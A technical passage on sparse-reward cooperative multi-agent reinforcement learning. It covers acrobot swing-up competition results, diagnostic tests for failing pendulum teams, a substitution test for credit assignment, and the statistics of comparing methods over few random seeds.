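The controller with the worst simulation scores was the only one that never failed on the real arm. MC-PILCO had learned from data recorded on that arm, while the others trained in simulation. (The EvolSAC team could not attend to tune its controller on site.)

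A check at the end of a trial does not show how long the arm stayed up, and the next year's event scored time above the line instead. According to DFKI's *ICRA 2025 Acrobot Real System Results*, the controller with the most swing-ups (19) kept the arm up for only 24.5 of 60 seconds in its best run, while the one with the fewest (10) kept it up for 46.5 seconds. A controller that keeps dropping the arm gets more chances to swing it up, so a high count can be a bad sign. *Real-Time Model Predictive Control for the Swing-Up Problem* (Burchard and Stark, 2025) appears to describe the controller that kept the arm up longest. It planned with a physics model rather than learning by trial and error. At each step it planned a short sequence of torques, applied the first and planned again.

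DFKI's *Benchmarking Global Swing-Up Policies on CloudPendulum Hardware* (2026) sets out stricter rules for the August 2026 final. Time above the line counted only if the tip stayed there for at least a second. Each run lasted 300 seconds, with disturbances unknown to the teams in advance, and the score was the average of 16 runs on four arms.

Both finalists used model predictive control. The winners, Karydakis and Chatzilygeroudis (2026), also published their own tests in *Real-Time Nonlinear MPC via Sequential Quadratic Programming*, where success meant at least five seconds upright. On the acrobot, their controller succeeded in all 10 undisturbed runs but in 7 of 10 when a random torque was applied to the arm, even with a small extra torque to offset friction in the joint without a motor.

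The same rules would also work for a pendulum team. Counting only unbroken stretches of at least 20 steps (one second) in the band gives no credit to rods that spin through it. The engineer can then knock one rod at a time and record how long the team takes to recover.

### From symptoms to causes

| Symptom | Likely causes | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| No reward ever seen | Joint success is too rare, one agent cannot do its own task, or the reward code is wrong | Start every rod upright, which should earn a reward at once. If it does, run the substitution test below. |
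| Reward seen but not repeated | The success was luck, or later updates undid it | Freeze the policies that earned it and run them for 100 more episodes. |
| One agent idle | Effort costs more than it gains, the agent has not learned, or the team does not need it | Retrain without the effort penalty, then with working teammates. In a successful team, switch the agent off and see whether the reward falls. |
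| Success collapses when one agent changes | The new agent is worse, or its teammates relied on the old one's habits | Compare each agent's own success before and after the change. Try an equally skilled agent from another run. |

*Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL* (2023) automates the check for an idle agent with *Agent Importance*, a difference reward whose default action is doing nothing. The paper warns that a motionless agent can still get in its teammates' way, and that some simulators have no do-nothing action. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (2024) uses random actions instead.

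Neither check works on a failing team with a threshold reward, because the team gets the same reward whether the agent acts perfectly or does nothing. The difference reward fails for the same reason. The engineer has to run the check on successful episodes or give the agent competent teammates.

*Beyond Task Performance* (2026) measures how much agents rely on one another by degrading one team's behaviour in controlled steps and plotting how far its partner team's performance falls. With separate pendulums, degrading one agent would lower joint success but should not change the other rods' own success. If their own success does fall during further training, the shared reward is probably penalising competent agents for a teammate's failure.

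When agents affect each other physically, the first to fail may not have caused the failure. Shefin and Le (2026), in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, attacked one agent and found that an untouched teammate sometimes looked faulty first. Their method, which also traces how failures spread, identified the true source in 88% to 99% of cases.

### The substitution test

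In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) define a coordination failure as a failure caused by incompatible choices rather than by one agent's inability to act well alone. They point out that a low team reward doesn't show which of the two is the cause. When a team's reward curve stays flat in training, substitution can show whether the problem lies in the team or in a single agent.

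1. Replace every agent but one with a controller that already works, such as the hand-designed swing-up and balancing controllers described earlier.
2. Check that the team earns no reward when the remaining agent does nothing.
3. Train that agent from scratch on the unchanged team reward, with the same network, settings and number of episodes as before.
4. Repeat with several random seeds.

If the learner now succeeds, the obstacle was that the reward was rare or that credit was hard to assign. If it still fails, the single-agent task is too hard for this algorithm under a sparse reward, and dividing credit better will not help.

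The test works because, when the learner's teammates are already succeeding, the shared reward depends on whether the learner succeeds too. Suppose two controllers have their rods up by step 60 and hold them there. By the uniform-angle estimate, an untrained third agent then earns a reward on about nine steps per episode, compared with 0.05 when all three are untrained.

Step 2 guards against a false pass. Under an any-success rule, the working controllers would earn the reward alone, and the learner could seem to succeed while idle. A false failure is also possible in a task such as carrying a shared load, because a controller designed for competent partners may fail when its partner is still learning.

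A pass does not show whether the obstacle was rare rewards or credit assignment. To find out, the engineer can restore all the learners and give the team a reward of 5 for each upright rod, which makes rewards frequent but still shared. If the team learns, rarity was the main obstacle. If it fails, even though each agent can learn when rewarded only for its own rod, the problem is credit assignment.

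Gross and colleagues propose a check that takes less computation, for trained agents that estimate their own returns. Agents that share a reward should predict similar returns, so if one predicts 100 and another 20, the team may be about to miscoordinate. In most of their tests, starting positions with such gaps exposed more failures than positions chosen at random or by a genetic search. The check is less suitable for the pendulums because each agent observes only its own rod. Even a perfect team would make different predictions when one rod starts upright and another at the bottom.

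### What a claim about credit assignment needs

Suppose a team with a new credit method beats a team without it. To attribute the improvement to better credit assignment, the researcher needs a run with local rewards and a baseline in which all agents share one advantage. The two teams also need equal tuning and the same exploration.

The local-reward run shows how much better credit assignment could improve performance. If it succeeds in 90% of episodes and the shared-advantage baseline in 40%, a credit method that reaches 60% has closed two fifths of the gap. If the local-reward run also reaches only 40%, credit assignment was probably not the problem. Ma and colleagues left out this run in 2021. The local-reward success rate is an approximate upper bound for separate pendulums, but not for tasks in which agents must help each other.

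The shared-advantage baseline should match the new method in everything except the advantage. Bui and colleagues included such a baseline, but they caution that each version collected its own data, so the difference may partly reflect the episodes collected. They also tested the credit directly with relay interventions, and Deshmukh and colleagues did so by measuring credit errors.

Tuning every algorithm equally takes many runs. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) tried 75 settings for each of five algorithms on each of three groups of tasks, with four seeds per setting, or 4,500 runs in total. On a sparse task, trying so many settings can also lead the researcher to choose one that succeeded by luck. If every setting succeeds in 30% of runs, and the runs are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one of the 75 settings succeeds with all four seeds. The researcher should therefore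 test the chosen setting again with new seeds.

Exploration matters because the method that finds the first reward sooner will usually win the comparison, however it divides credit. One remedy is to train a single team until it succeeds in, say, 5% of episodes, then start both methods from copies of its policies and stored experience. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) controls for part of this problem by giving every method the same initial weights for each of 25 seeds. That removes chance differences between the starting networks, but the runs soon diverge and may find their first rewards at different times.

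### All-or-nothing runs and the number of seeds

Runs on a sparse task tend to end near zero or near the maximum, depending on whether the team had a few early successes. If three of five runs reach 1,000 and two stay at 0, the average is 600, which is far from the score of any run. Reporting how many runs reached a passing score chosen in advance is more informative.

Five successes in five runs are not conclusive, because a method with a true success rate of 55% would achieve them 5% of the time. By the same standard, ten out of ten rules out rates below about 74%, and 20 out of 20 rules out rates below 86%. Failures are just as uncertain. Bui and colleagues report MAPPO's result as 0.00 ± 0.00 over five seeds in the four StarCraft scenarios where it won nothing. The ± 0.00 means only that the five runs failed alike, and up to 45% of new runs might still succeed.

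Comparing two methods takes even more runs. With five runs each, five successes against two could easily be chance (p = 0.17 by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts). Five against one is only just significant at the usual 5% level. It takes about 20 seeds per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a method that succeeds in 90% of runs and one that succeeds in 50%.

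Detecting small gains takes many seeds even when runs vary less. *What Broke & Why* calculates from the variation between its own runs that a 5-point gain needs 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain 99. Halving the gain quadruples the number of seeds needed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a 2021 analysis of Atari games in which comparing average scores from five runs gave a false positive more than half the time.

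*CRAX* (2026) ran 20 seeds on eight control tasks. The 95% confidence interval extended about 40% either side of the average score with three seeds and 22% with five, and three seeds were too few to rank the methods. The paper reports little benefit from using more than five seeds on most of its tasks, but that finding does not apply to runs that either succeed or fail outright. If 60% of such runs succeed, the 95% interval for the success rate is 23% to 88% with five seeds and 39% to 78% with 20.

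Some standard statistics also work badly here. The 2021 analysis recommends the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs before averaging. If 4 of 20 runs succeed, all four successes are dropped and the interquartile mean is zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed scores. But if five runs all succeed with the same score, every resample is identical, so the interval has no width.

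*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses the bootstrap for average scores. For the share of successful runs, it uses Wilson intervals, which are designed for proportions. With 50 successes in 50 runs, the Wilson interval is 92.9% to 100%.

The textbook also advises correcting for multiple comparisons. If a researcher compares ten useless methods with a baseline at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to work. The simplest correction divides the threshold by ten, to 0.5%. With five runs per method, a method that succeeded in every run would then fail the test even if the baseline never succeeded (p = 0.8%).
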